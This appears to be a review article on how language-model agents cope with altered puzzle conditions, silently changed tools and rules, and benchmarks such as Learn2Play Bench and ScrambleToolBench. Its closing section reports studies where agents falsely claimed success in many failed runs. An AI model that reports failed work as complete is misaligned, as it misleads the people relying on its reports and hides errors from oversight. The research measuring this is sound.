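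Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which built in some gap between scores on the original and altered versions. Thirty-two of the altered problems have no solution, and o1 recognised this in only 13.8% of its attempts. But those problems don't account for the result, because o1's score on the other 126 works out at about 34%.

A more serious objection is that the models may have taken the change for a typing error. A person who asks when two cars will meet presumably believes that they will, and a helpful assistant might answer the question it thinks the person meant. The researchers therefore added a line to the prompt guaranteeing that the problems were correct and telling the model to follow their literal meaning. This raised o1's score from 29.9% to 41.0%, so assumed typos explain part of the gap. The line may also have partly defeated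 its purpose, since a guarantee that a problem is correct suggests that it has a solution. On the original problems, the added line lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models had become overly strict about wording, for example refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

### Reasoning that overrides a stated condition

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether models miss an altered condition or read it and then set it aside. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles. One variation made the rabbits in Fibonacci's problem "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile and computed the Fibonacci sequence anyway. Another prompt stated that the puzzle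 was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated that statement as a typo.

The researchers had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether the solver had grasped the conditions. They then counted correct answers among those attempts only:

p-pass@1 = Σₖ pₖcₖ / Σₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is 1 if attempt k shows that the model understood the conditions and 0 if not, and cₖ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. If a model understands the conditions in 10 of 16 attempts and answers 4 of those 10 correctly, it scores 40%.

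Several of the models can run with or without extended reasoning, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning unusually well. The table shows the puzzle results in percent, first without reasoning and then with it. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, and R1 is the reasoning version.

| Model | Correct answers | Conditions understood |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 / 37.2 | 84.2 / 96.3 |
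| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 / 38.0 | 86.2 / 97.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0 / 50.6 | 80.0 / 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 / 65.6 | 94.1 / 94.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 / 52.8 | 89.3 / 79.7 |

With reasoning, Qwen3-32B understood the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. Even when it understood them, it answered incorrectly in 62% of attempts. The model stated the rule and then didn't follow it, much as the accounts agent might write that a payment fell short and then keep paying. Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happens: the model considers so many readings of a condition that it abandons the plain one, assumes that the user made a mistake, or attends to only some of the instructions.

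Reasoning doesn't always produce the gap, since it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The puzzle results also come from only ten underlying puzzles, and a model that has trouble with one will fail all of that puzzle's variations. But most models, including both Qwen3 models, show the same pattern on the mathematics problems.

Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Extra reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a solution it had found, so the effect of longer reasoning seems to depend on the situation. A model that writes more has more chances to consider an odd fact, but also to explain it away.

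### Games with new payoffs

In the tasks so far, the model answers one question and gets no feedback. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games, in which a model sees the outcome of each round and can correct itself. The models tested were also from 2024 and 2025, and included Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

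One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 4 points, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 1. In a single round, defection earns more points whatever the other player does. The researchers then changed the payoffs to those of the Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. They also renamed the actions without changing any payoffs.

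New names alone hardly affected the stronger models, but they made Mistral Large erratic and slow to adapt. New payoffs were harder to adapt to. Many models moved towards cooperation, some only after several rounds of playing safe. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious and often failed to benefit from the new rules, although they were among the most advanced models. They had also cooperated less in the ordinary game, where defection is easier to justify.

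In the other game, Rock–Paper–Scissors, the researchers tripled the stakes whenever Rock met Paper. A player who wants to be unexploitable should no longer choose evenly. If r, p and s are the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors, each action must do equally well against them:

s − 3p = 3r − s = p − r = 0

This gives r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. The best defence is to play Scissors three-fifths of the time, although Scissors isn't part of the pair whose value changed. An opponent who always played Paper would gain an average of 2/3 of a point per round from a player who still chose evenly.

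Many models went on choosing the three actions nearly equally often, which shows that they had kept the old strategy. Georgousis and colleagues connect this with the models' scores of around zero, but the scores are poor evidence because two perfect players would also average zero. Even so, a model could register the new stakes and still fail to work out how to respond, because finding the 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 split takes some algebra.

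*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a sharper design, with variants that make the familiar behaviour unprofitable. One variant, for instance, rewards players for choosing different names in a game that normally rewards matching. The researchers classify each model as following the payoffs, following the usual script, or mixing the two, and separately check whether it recognises the game. Because the usual script is unprofitable in these variants, a model that sticks to it can't be mistaken for a cautious one.

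### Were the altered questions fair?

Some of the reported losses may come from bad questions. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple varied school mathematics problems. When they added an irrelevant remark containing a number, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many people took this as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

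A re-test in March 2026 used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released the questions with added remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. The models' accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then labelled each remark as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Only 117 questions had remarks it labelled truly irrelevant, and on these the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. One rejected remark said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", and the models took this into account, as a sensible reader would.

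The re-test suggests that the gap was never as large as reported, at least on questions like these. The version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared did as well on the audited questions as the newer models did, so the good results don't show that models have improved.

The audit may also have removed fair questions that models find hard. It removed 88% of the questions, including one that mentioned that bags of the same kind held 8 kg last season, which is no more confusing than a remark it kept about unpaid leave in an earlier month. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions and often disagreed with GPT-5.5 about which to keep, although the loss was negligible with its selection too. A language model that judges which questions are ambiguous tends to remove the ones that confuse language models. With 117 questions and an accuracy of around 95%, the margin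 of error on a single score is about 4 points, so a small loss could go undetected.

The result carries over only partly to the other tests. GSM-Symbolic added a distraction, while RoR-Bench and the altered puzzles changed a condition that decides the answer. People also checked those items for ambiguity. For example, one item describes rabbits as "permanently infertile", which rules out more rabbits on any reading. Still, the re-test is a reason not to treat a fall in accuracy as a measure of bad habits until someone has read the questions.

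### Rules that agents learn by acting

Unlike these studies, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) included the strongest models of 2026 and tested something closer to an agent's work. It uses 20 text games written with hidden rules, some of which go against common sense. In one game, hard work doesn't lead to promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch does. The agent plays the five hardest games 10 times each and the others 5 times each, and it can use what it learned in earlier rounds.

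The table shows scores out of 100 for seven of the 11 models, all run in the same harness, OpenCode. "Best" is the highest score in a series of rounds, averaged over three separate series. "Gain" is the average score in the last rounds minus the average in the first rounds, using two rounds at each end for short games and three for long ones.

| Model | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
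| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The study by Li and colleagues is the best support for the view that better models close the gap. In the logs, they found that Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max formed a theory of the hidden rule, tested it, and revised it when an observation didn't fit. Weaker models sometimes kept repeating an action after it had stopped working. In a game about a king's tastes in food, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, whatever the king had accepted or refused. These are examples rather than counts, but the scores are consistent with them.

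A newer model isn't always better, however, as the two Gemini models show. The harness also affects the score a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That difference is larger than the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, which came sixth.

Strong models also failed in familiar ways. In one run, Claude Opus 5 failed several times to make valuable gems, concluded that it was impossible, and kept to the recipes it knew. In another game, the same model learned and listed the rules about which guests could sleep in which rooms, then filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe. It didn't use the rules to plan until the next round.

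The best human players reached 84.3, above every agent. But Li and colleagues picked the top player for each game from a group of 21 to 30 students, so this is a composite of top players' scores, not a typical person's score. The top players' average over all rounds was 53.5, below that of Claude Opus 5.5.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen more steeply. This benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation places an agent in unfamiliar visual environments whose rules it must discover by acting. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the best score by a leading model at the March release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's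 Standard harness, which is the figure to compare with other models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which manages the model's context with features that OpenAI designed.

A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is hard to explain except by better models, and it rules out any general claim that language-model agents can't learn from feedback. But the same model's scores differed by 37 points between the harnesses on the same day, so the software that controls what a model remembers still has a large effect. A higher score also doesn't show that an agent gives up mistaken beliefs more quickly, because the agent could have improved by seeing the environment more clearly or exploring more of it.

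### Obeying a rule, learning one and noticing a change

Suppose the accounts agent has to send $250 through a tool that takes amounts in cents. If the tool's description specifies this, the agent only has to follow it and enter 25,000. The description conflicts with the agent's habit of writing amounts in dollars, and the agent fails if it follows the habit instead. Altered-rule tasks test the ability to follow a stated rule over a habit.

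If the tool is new and its description doesn't mention units, the agent has to learn which units it uses, for example by making a small payment and checking the balance. The agent can tell that it lacks this information, so it has a reason to experiment and to take every result seriously. Learn2Play Bench and ARC-AGI-3 test this kind of learning.

If the tool has worked in dollars for a year and then switches without warning, the agent already has a rule supported by a year of evidence, and it has no cue to experiment. It has to notice the one observation that doesn't fit and decide whether it indicates a new rule or a temporary fault. Success at learning hidden rules doesn't establish this ability, because each game in Learn2Play Bench keeps the same underlying rule from round to round, so an agent that has found the rule never has to give it up.

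The difference shows in how much an agent should conclude from the same evidence. Let p be the probability, before the agent looks at the balance, that the tool now counts in cents. Let e be the chance of an equally odd balance if it still counts in dollars, for example because the payment is pending. If a switch to cents always produces the odd balance, then by Bayes' rule

P(cents | odd balance) = p / (p + (1 − p)e)

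With a new tool, the agent might start from p = 0.5. If e is 0.01, one odd balance raises the probability to 99%, and the agent should switch to cents. With a tool that has worked in dollars for a year, p might be 0.001. The same balance then raises it to only 9%, and a second, independent odd balance raises it to 91%. After the first odd balance from this tool, the agent should stop paying and check again before deciding whether to switch.

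## Whether agents notice a rule or tool that changes without warning

The number of wrong payments after the switch to cents isn't enough to show whether the accounts agent noticed the change. The agent may never have learned that the tool took dollars. It may not have read a balance since the switch, so it had nothing to notice. Or it may get just as many payments wrong when nothing changes.

A sound test therefore begins with a rule that the agent has shown it follows, for example by making ten correct payments in a row. The researcher then changes the rule without telling the agent, but leaves evidence of the change that the agent can observe. As a control, a copy of the agent continues from the same point under the old rule. This helps distinguish a reaction to the change from ordinary variation between runs, and shows how often the agent suspects a change that hasn't happened.

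The test also needs to measure detection and recovery separately, because an agent can do one without the other. An agent that stops paying after the first odd balance but never works out the new unit has detected the change without recovering from it. An agent that routinely sends every request through two tools may keep getting results without noticing that one has stopped working.

### Card sorting

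Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since 1948 to study how people respond to unannounced rule changes. The player matches each new card to one of four reference cards by colour, shape or number of symbols. The player learns whether each match was correct but isn't told which attribute counts. The rule changes from time to time, and continuing to match by the old attribute is called perseveration.

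Researchers who gave this test to language models reached opposite conclusions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Over 64 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people, and the other four models did significantly better. Yet those four made more perseverative errors than other errors, while the people made fewer.

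A perfect player would show the same pattern, even though it looks like rigidity. After a hidden change, the player's first answer follows the old rule because the player has no reason yet to drop it. This unavoidable mistake fits Li and colleagues' definition of a perseverative error, a wrong match that results from applying an earlier rule after a change. The player then has two attributes left to try and picks the wrong one half of the time, which is a different kind of error. A perfect player therefore averages one perseverative error and half an error of the other kind per change. The models' pattern may only mean that they made few careless mistakes.

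de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found much worse performance. They tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered correctly in 27% to 44% of trials, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier research, and followed the previous rule in 31% to 50%. They got no better as a rule stayed in force, and their accuracy fell over the course of the conversation.

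These models seem to have had trouble learning any rule, which is a different problem from failing to give one up. A player picking one of the three attributes at random would be right a third of the time and follow the previous rule another third of the time. Gemma 2 9B was right 27% of the time, followed the previous rule 36% of the time and made other errors 36% of the time, so random guessing explains its results at least as well as perseveration. Perseveration is more plausible for Qwen2 7B, which followed the previous rule in half of all trials and made other errors in only 6%.

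The schedules also differed. Li and colleagues changed the rule only after eight correct answers in a row, so a player had always found the rule before it changed. de Langis and colleagues changed it after 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had found it. de Langis and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning step by step, because the human version gives people little time to think, and compressed the larger models to fit their hardware. Their prompts presented the test as one long chat, while Li and colleagues listed the earlier choices and results again in each round. These differences could all have favoured the models that Li and colleagues tested, which were probably stronger anyway. Prompt wording is a less likely cause, since GPT-4o behaved much the same across 15 variations of the test.

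Newer results support the favourable conclusion, at least for text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and let them reason before each answer. A player completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row and scores five divided by the number of guesses this took, so seven guesses give a score of 0.71. Even a perfect player usually scores below 1 because of the first error after the rule changes. Eleven people averaged 0.78 without a written history of their moves and 0.84 with one. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text versions, but models did worse when they saw the cards as pictures.

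Haznitrama and colleagues also used a measure of perseveration that leaves out the unavoidable error:

PR = (turns on which the player uses a ruled-out attribute) / (turns with at least one ruled-out attribute)

An attribute counts as ruled out only once feedback under the current rule has contradicted it. On the picture versions, the weaker models returned to ruled-out attributes. They also stopped following rules they had already found, which is a different error from failing to give up an old rule.

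The conflict therefore seems to come mainly from weaker models that had to answer without reasoning, and from error counts that mix perseveration with guesses and unavoidable mistakes. But success at card sorting is weak evidence that an agent would notice a change during its work. Li and colleagues and de Langis and colleagues both told the players that the rule could change. They also told them whether each answer was right, and the players' only task was to find the rule. The accounts agent, by contrast, has invoices to pay and no reason to expect the payment tool to change.

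### Tools that stop working during a session

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) put a similar change into an agent's ordinary work. On each of 90 turns, a simulated user asks the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent has to gather information such as the participants' preferences and time zones, find a free slot and draft an email. It has 15 tools for finding slots, in three groups of five. All take the same inputs and have neutral descriptions, but only one group works at a time. The others report only that they failed.

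Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches. In one, B keeps working; in another, A works again; and in the third, C works for the first time. After turn 65, each branch splits in the same way, so each tree has nine endings. The branches start from identical histories, so any consistent difference between them must come from the change. Ye ran 16 trees for each of four models, all in the open-source harness Hermes Agent.

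Set-shifting accuracy measures how far an agent confines itself to the working tools:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Each s is the share of the agent's slot-finding calls that went to the working group of tools in one stretch of the session. The first s covers the stretch after the first change. An agent that calls one working tool and one failed tool on every turn has a share of 0.5 in each stretch, so its accuracy over three stretches is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, even though it finds a slot every time.

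Ye therefore also recorded how often agents completed the task. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools it needs, and takes no forbidden action such as sending the email. For turns 41 to 65, the table gives the share of calls to the working group and then the completion rate, both in percent.

| Model | B keeps working | Back to A | Switch to C |
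|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 / 98 | 52 / 100 | 25 / 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 / 94 | 53 / 75 | 40 / 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40 / 100 | 82 / 99 | 17 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70 / 80 | 74 / 74 | 23 / 39 |

GPT-5.5 habitually called several groups in the same turn, so only 52% of its calls went to the working group even when nothing changed. Its low accuracy after the switch to C (0.14) therefore doesn't mean that it missed the change. The groups it called usually included the right one, so it still completed 87% of its turns after the switch.

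The control branch, in which B kept working, gives a fairer measure of the damage. Compared with that branch, the switch to C lowered completion by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 40 for MiMo-V2.5 and 41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Calling several groups protects an agent only partly. When A had returned to service and C then replaced it, GPT-5.5 completed 69% of its turns, compared with 100% when A stayed.

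The return to A is much weaker evidence of adaptation, because an agent that never gave up A will appear to adapt once A works again. MiMo-V2.5 sent 82% of its calls to A in that branch, but it had also kept calling A while only B worked. The switch to C is the better test because an agent can't pass it by repeating an earlier choice.

For an error to count as perseveration, the agent must also have settled on the old group. Ye's criterion was that at least 80% of calls went to B just before turn 41. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met it in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10, but GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 each met it in only two. In the DeepSeek and Gemini runs that qualified, when the agent missed C, it almost always went back to B, which is perseveration in the usual sense.

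Two of the published runs failed in different ways. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used only A since the start, although A had stopped working at turn 16. At turn 41 it tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed," and did nothing about the cause. It then took a time from the time-zone tool and drafted the email. It repeated these steps on every turn until the branch ended.

In the other run, MiMo-V2.5 responded to the switch by making more than twice as many calls, all to A and B. It interpreted the failures as a lack of free time in the morning and drafted an email asking for other days. A measure of detection might count this as a success because the model's behavior changed immediately, but it had misidentified the problem.

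### Prompts that make agents switch

MiMo-V2.5's mistake suggests the failure signal may have been too vague. Ye tested this on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a clearer message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Their accuracy barely changed, from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, there were only four or five runs with the clearer message, and the test left out MiMo-V2.5, the model most likely to benefit.

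Telling the agent what to do was far more effective for some models. Ye's adaptive prompt tells the agent to reuse whichever tool succeeded most recently, to switch groups as soon as it fails, and not to mix groups in the same turn. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average accuracy across the nine endings rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74. Accuracy hardly changed for MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32).

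Part of GPT-5.5's gain comes from the scoring, because an agent that switches from calling two groups to calling only the working one doubles its share without noticing the change any sooner. But the ban on mixing can't explain the whole improvement. Without the prompt, GPT-5.5 missed the working group in 18% of turns after switches to C, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed it in 36%. Both figures fell to zero with the prompt. In one DeepSeek run, the agent tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, and used only C from then on.

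These two models evidently could read the failures and act on them. But the prompt also warned them that tools can stop working and told them how to respond, so the higher scores don't show that the models would detect a change on their own. The gain fits Kraishan's finding that a general request to check every result is not enough. The other two models didn't follow even a specific procedure.

Whether agents call several groups also depends on how the tools are described. Ye ran versions about cloud storage and software incidents, describing the groups either as parts of one service or as competing providers. In the storage version, describing them as competitors reduced GPT-5.5's calls from all five groups per turn to about one and raised its accuracy from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also went from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but it tended to settle on one that didn't work. GPT-5.5 may therefore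 call several groups more because it reasonably interprets them as complementary than to guard against failure.

The main results don't seem to depend on the harness, since GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 behaved similarly in a different one. In a check of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 also called several groups after the switch to C and completed 99% of its turns. Too few models were tested to say that stronger ones generally behave this way.

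Ye's design is well suited to measuring the effect of a change, but the changes it tests are unusually clear. One group always works and the other two never do, so a single failure is enough reason to switch. Real services also fail at random, so an agent that followed the adaptive prompt when using them would often abandon a good tool. Ye's agents also get explicit failures after the silent change of group, whereas the payment tool that switches to cents keeps returning "ok".

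### Commands that exchange names

A tool can also keep running but start doing something different. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 commands for a simulated computer system, including ones that list files and test network connections. Each command has a meaningless name, such as fn_3d8a, so the agent has to find out what it does by trying it. Each episode has five tasks, with a limit of 100 actions per task. In the version with mapping drift, seven of the names switch to different functions between tasks.

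Changing tools explains only a small part of the headline fall in the average completion rate of 15 models, from 93% to 3%. Meaningless names alone reduced completion to 32%, and exchanging the names lowered it further to 23%. The 3% comes from a version that also has random timeouts and strict time limits. The effect of changing tools is therefore the 9-point drop from 32% to 23%, but this average is hard to interpret because six of the models completed no episodes when the names stayed fixed and so couldn't do worse.

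The next table covers the models that completed at least 45% of episodes with fixed names. Each cell gives the figure for fixed names first, then the figure for exchanged names. The action counts include only completed episodes.

| Model | Episodes completed | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% / 100% | 115.8 / 193.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 90% | 80.8 / 152.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% / 90% | 94.5 / 162.7 |
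| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% / 35% | 106.6 / 158.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 55% / 25% | 129.7 / 203.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% / 0% | 92.3 / none completed |

The strongest models nearly always recovered, but they needed many more actions. With only 20 episodes per condition, a drop from 100% to 90% is two episodes.

Toh and colleagues measured belief inertia by counting calls to names that no longer did what the agent had learned. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 of these stale calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Some stale calls are unavoidable, because an agent has to call a changed name to discover the change. A low count isn't always a good sign, since GPT-5.4 Mini made only 0.02 per task but ended every failed episode early and solved almost nothing.

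One of Qwen's runs shows inertia more clearly than the counts do. The agent had learned that a command searched for files. After the command names were swapped, that command returned an empty list, and the agent kept calling it with new search patterns, reasoning that the file might have a numeric suffix. The labels on a command's output stay with the function when its name changes, so the agent could have inferred from the different labels that it was no longer running a file search.

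### Cycle tracing

These labels can also help the agent recover quickly. Suppose three commands, P, Q and R, exchange functions, and the agent needs the function that used to be at P. It calls P and recognises the output as what Q used to return. Q's function must have moved, so the agent calls Q next and gets what R used to return. It then calls R and finds the function it needs. Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing.

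In the benchmark, each exchange forms a single cycle of seven names, so tracing takes at most six extra calls, while trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average. A task needs four functions, and sometimes none of them has moved, so the expected extra cost is

[1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)] × 6 ≈ 4.25 calls per task

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of the four functions was among the seven that moved. The calculation assumes that the agent has an up-to-date list of all 28 functions.

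Toh and colleagues counted the actions each model used in tasks two to five beyond the minimum of five per task. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro's excess was 5.6 times the number of actions that tracing requires, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 7.5 times. But the models also used more than five actions per task when no names changed. Compared with those runs, exchanging names added 18.8 actions per task for Gemini and 20.6 for Claude, which is 4.4 and 4.8 times the number that tracing requires. Neither model had tried all the functions by the end of the first task, so part of the remaining excess comes from incomplete information about the functions.

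The evidence that the models didn't trace the cycle is stronger. After encountering a changed command, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice, a small but statistically significant difference.

The models missed a clever shortcut, tracing the chain, but that is a much smaller failing than missing the change. Real updates seldom permute the names of a system's functions, so an agent has little reason to expect a cycle. Exhaustive search is wasteful, but it let the best models finish. More reasoning also helped, though it didn't lead them to trace the chain. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on the drift episodes rose from 10% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 60% to 100%.

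The random timeouts test whether agents can tell noise from a lasting change. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a call immediately after 71.8% of timeouts, while the small gpt-oss-20b never did. Telling them apart is easier here than in many real systems, because noise produces a timeout message, while a changed name produces an error about the arguments or the output of another function. Even so, Claude's stale calls rose from 2.33 to 5.32 per task when timeouts and time limits were added to the exchanges. The noise may have made Claude slower to stop using an old name, but the time limits could also be responsible.

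### Finding the moment of change

ScrambleToolBench measures detection only indirectly, through what the agent does next. AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tests it directly. An agent first explores a small grid world for as long as it chooses. In the change-detection task, it then acts in a version of that world where one rule changes partway through, and has to identify the step when the change happened. It gets full marks for the exact step, partial credit for a later one and nothing for an earlier one, so false alarms are penalised. The agent doesn't have to adapt to the new rule, so the task measures detection separately from recovery.

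People outscored all five models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, not a typical person's score. Warrier and colleagues chose that percentile to exclude people who made little effort. If six of the 20 found the exact step and the other 14 scored nothing, the human score for that problem would be perfect. Each model had only one attempt.

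Poor exploration may also explain some of the models' errors. About a quarter of people's distinct actions were resetting the world to its starting state or waiting to see what happened on its own, compared with less than 7% for every model. An agent that has learned the original rules badly can't tell when one of them changes, so a low score may reflect poor learning rather than a failure to notice the change.

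The AutumnBench task also includes a warning that a change is coming, which the accounts agent does not get. AutumnBench can therefore show whether an agent can find a change it is looking for, but not whether it would look without a warning.

In another AutumnBench task, models have to supply a missing part of a picture. Some recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered according to those rules. Warrier and colleagues base this on examples of the models' reasoning, so it isn't clear how often it happened.

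### Corrected answers and edited code

If an environment points out the contradiction itself, the test is only whether the agent revises its beliefs. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 474 games in which a model asks questions to discover something hidden, such as the structure of a graph. In one version, the environment answers the second question wrongly and openly corrects itself on the next turn. The model has had almost no time to build on the false answer, yet they report that success fell much more than when they added irrelevant text.

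This is good evidence that agents can still do worse after an announced correction, but it doesn't show whether they notice a change. Some of the loss might also come from something other than stubborn beliefs. The ordinary games contain neither a false answer nor a correction, so the unusual message itself may confuse the model. A game in which the environment corrects a detail irrelevant to the solution would be a useful control. The false answer also stays in the context, where it could influence later steps, as Gumaan found failed calls do.

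*SWE-Touch* (2026) concerns a more ordinary change, in which users edit the code while an agent is working on it. The agent may have read a file before the edit and still be planning from the old version. The edit may not cause an immediate failure, so the agent may have no contradiction to notice until it rereads the file or a test gives an unexpected result. A log of which files the agent opened after the edit would show whether it never saw the new code or saw it and kept following its old plan.

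When a test changes a rule or tool halfway through a run, a better control is a run with the same change from the start than a run with no change, because the change itself could make the task harder. If the agent succeeds when the change is there from the start but fails when it comes halfway through, the difficulty lies in the timing.

An agent that opens an edited file sees the new content, but the payment tool gives the same reply before and after the switch to cents. To test whether agents notice the switch, a researcher would need a tool that keeps returning "ok", along with a balance that the agent has some reason to read but no instruction to check.

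## Whether agents report failures as failures

Suppose the accounts agent has finished its run but the firm still owes Harlow $247.50. The person who set the task will probably read only the final message. If the agent reports "All three invoices paid in full", nobody will investigate until Harlow complains.

That false report of success has two possible explanations. The agent may never have connected the odd balance with the payment, in which case its report is wrong but matches what it had concluded. Or it may have written in its reasoning that the payment fell short and then left this out of the message. The user is misinformed either way, but only in the first case does the agent need help noticing the failure.

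### Matching claims to the state of the environment

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program determines whether a run failed solely by comparing the environment's final state with the state the task calls for.

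Advani then searched the closing message of every failed run for preset phrases. He counted phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" as claims of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "unable to process" as admissions of failure. A failed run with a claim and no admission was classed as a false success, and one with both or neither as ambiguous. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

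| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | Admissions, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 6% |

In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of failed runs, but in only about one in ten of all runs. For individual models, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A model with a high share can still mislead few users if it seldom fails.

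The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can check the state independently, which would expose a false claim. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

Searching for phrases can also mislabel a run. If an agent cancels a booking it should have refused to cancel and writes that the booking "has been cancelled", the claim is true but the run counts as a false success. A human annotator who saw the full runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200, so such cases may be uncommon.

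In AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". With the other two, agents claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status.

That share excludes another 1,042 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Counting all of those as failures lowers the share of false successes to 49%. The result looks worse from the user's side, because about 71% of the 2,014 "success" statuses written by agents with these two designs were false.

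### What a false success can hide

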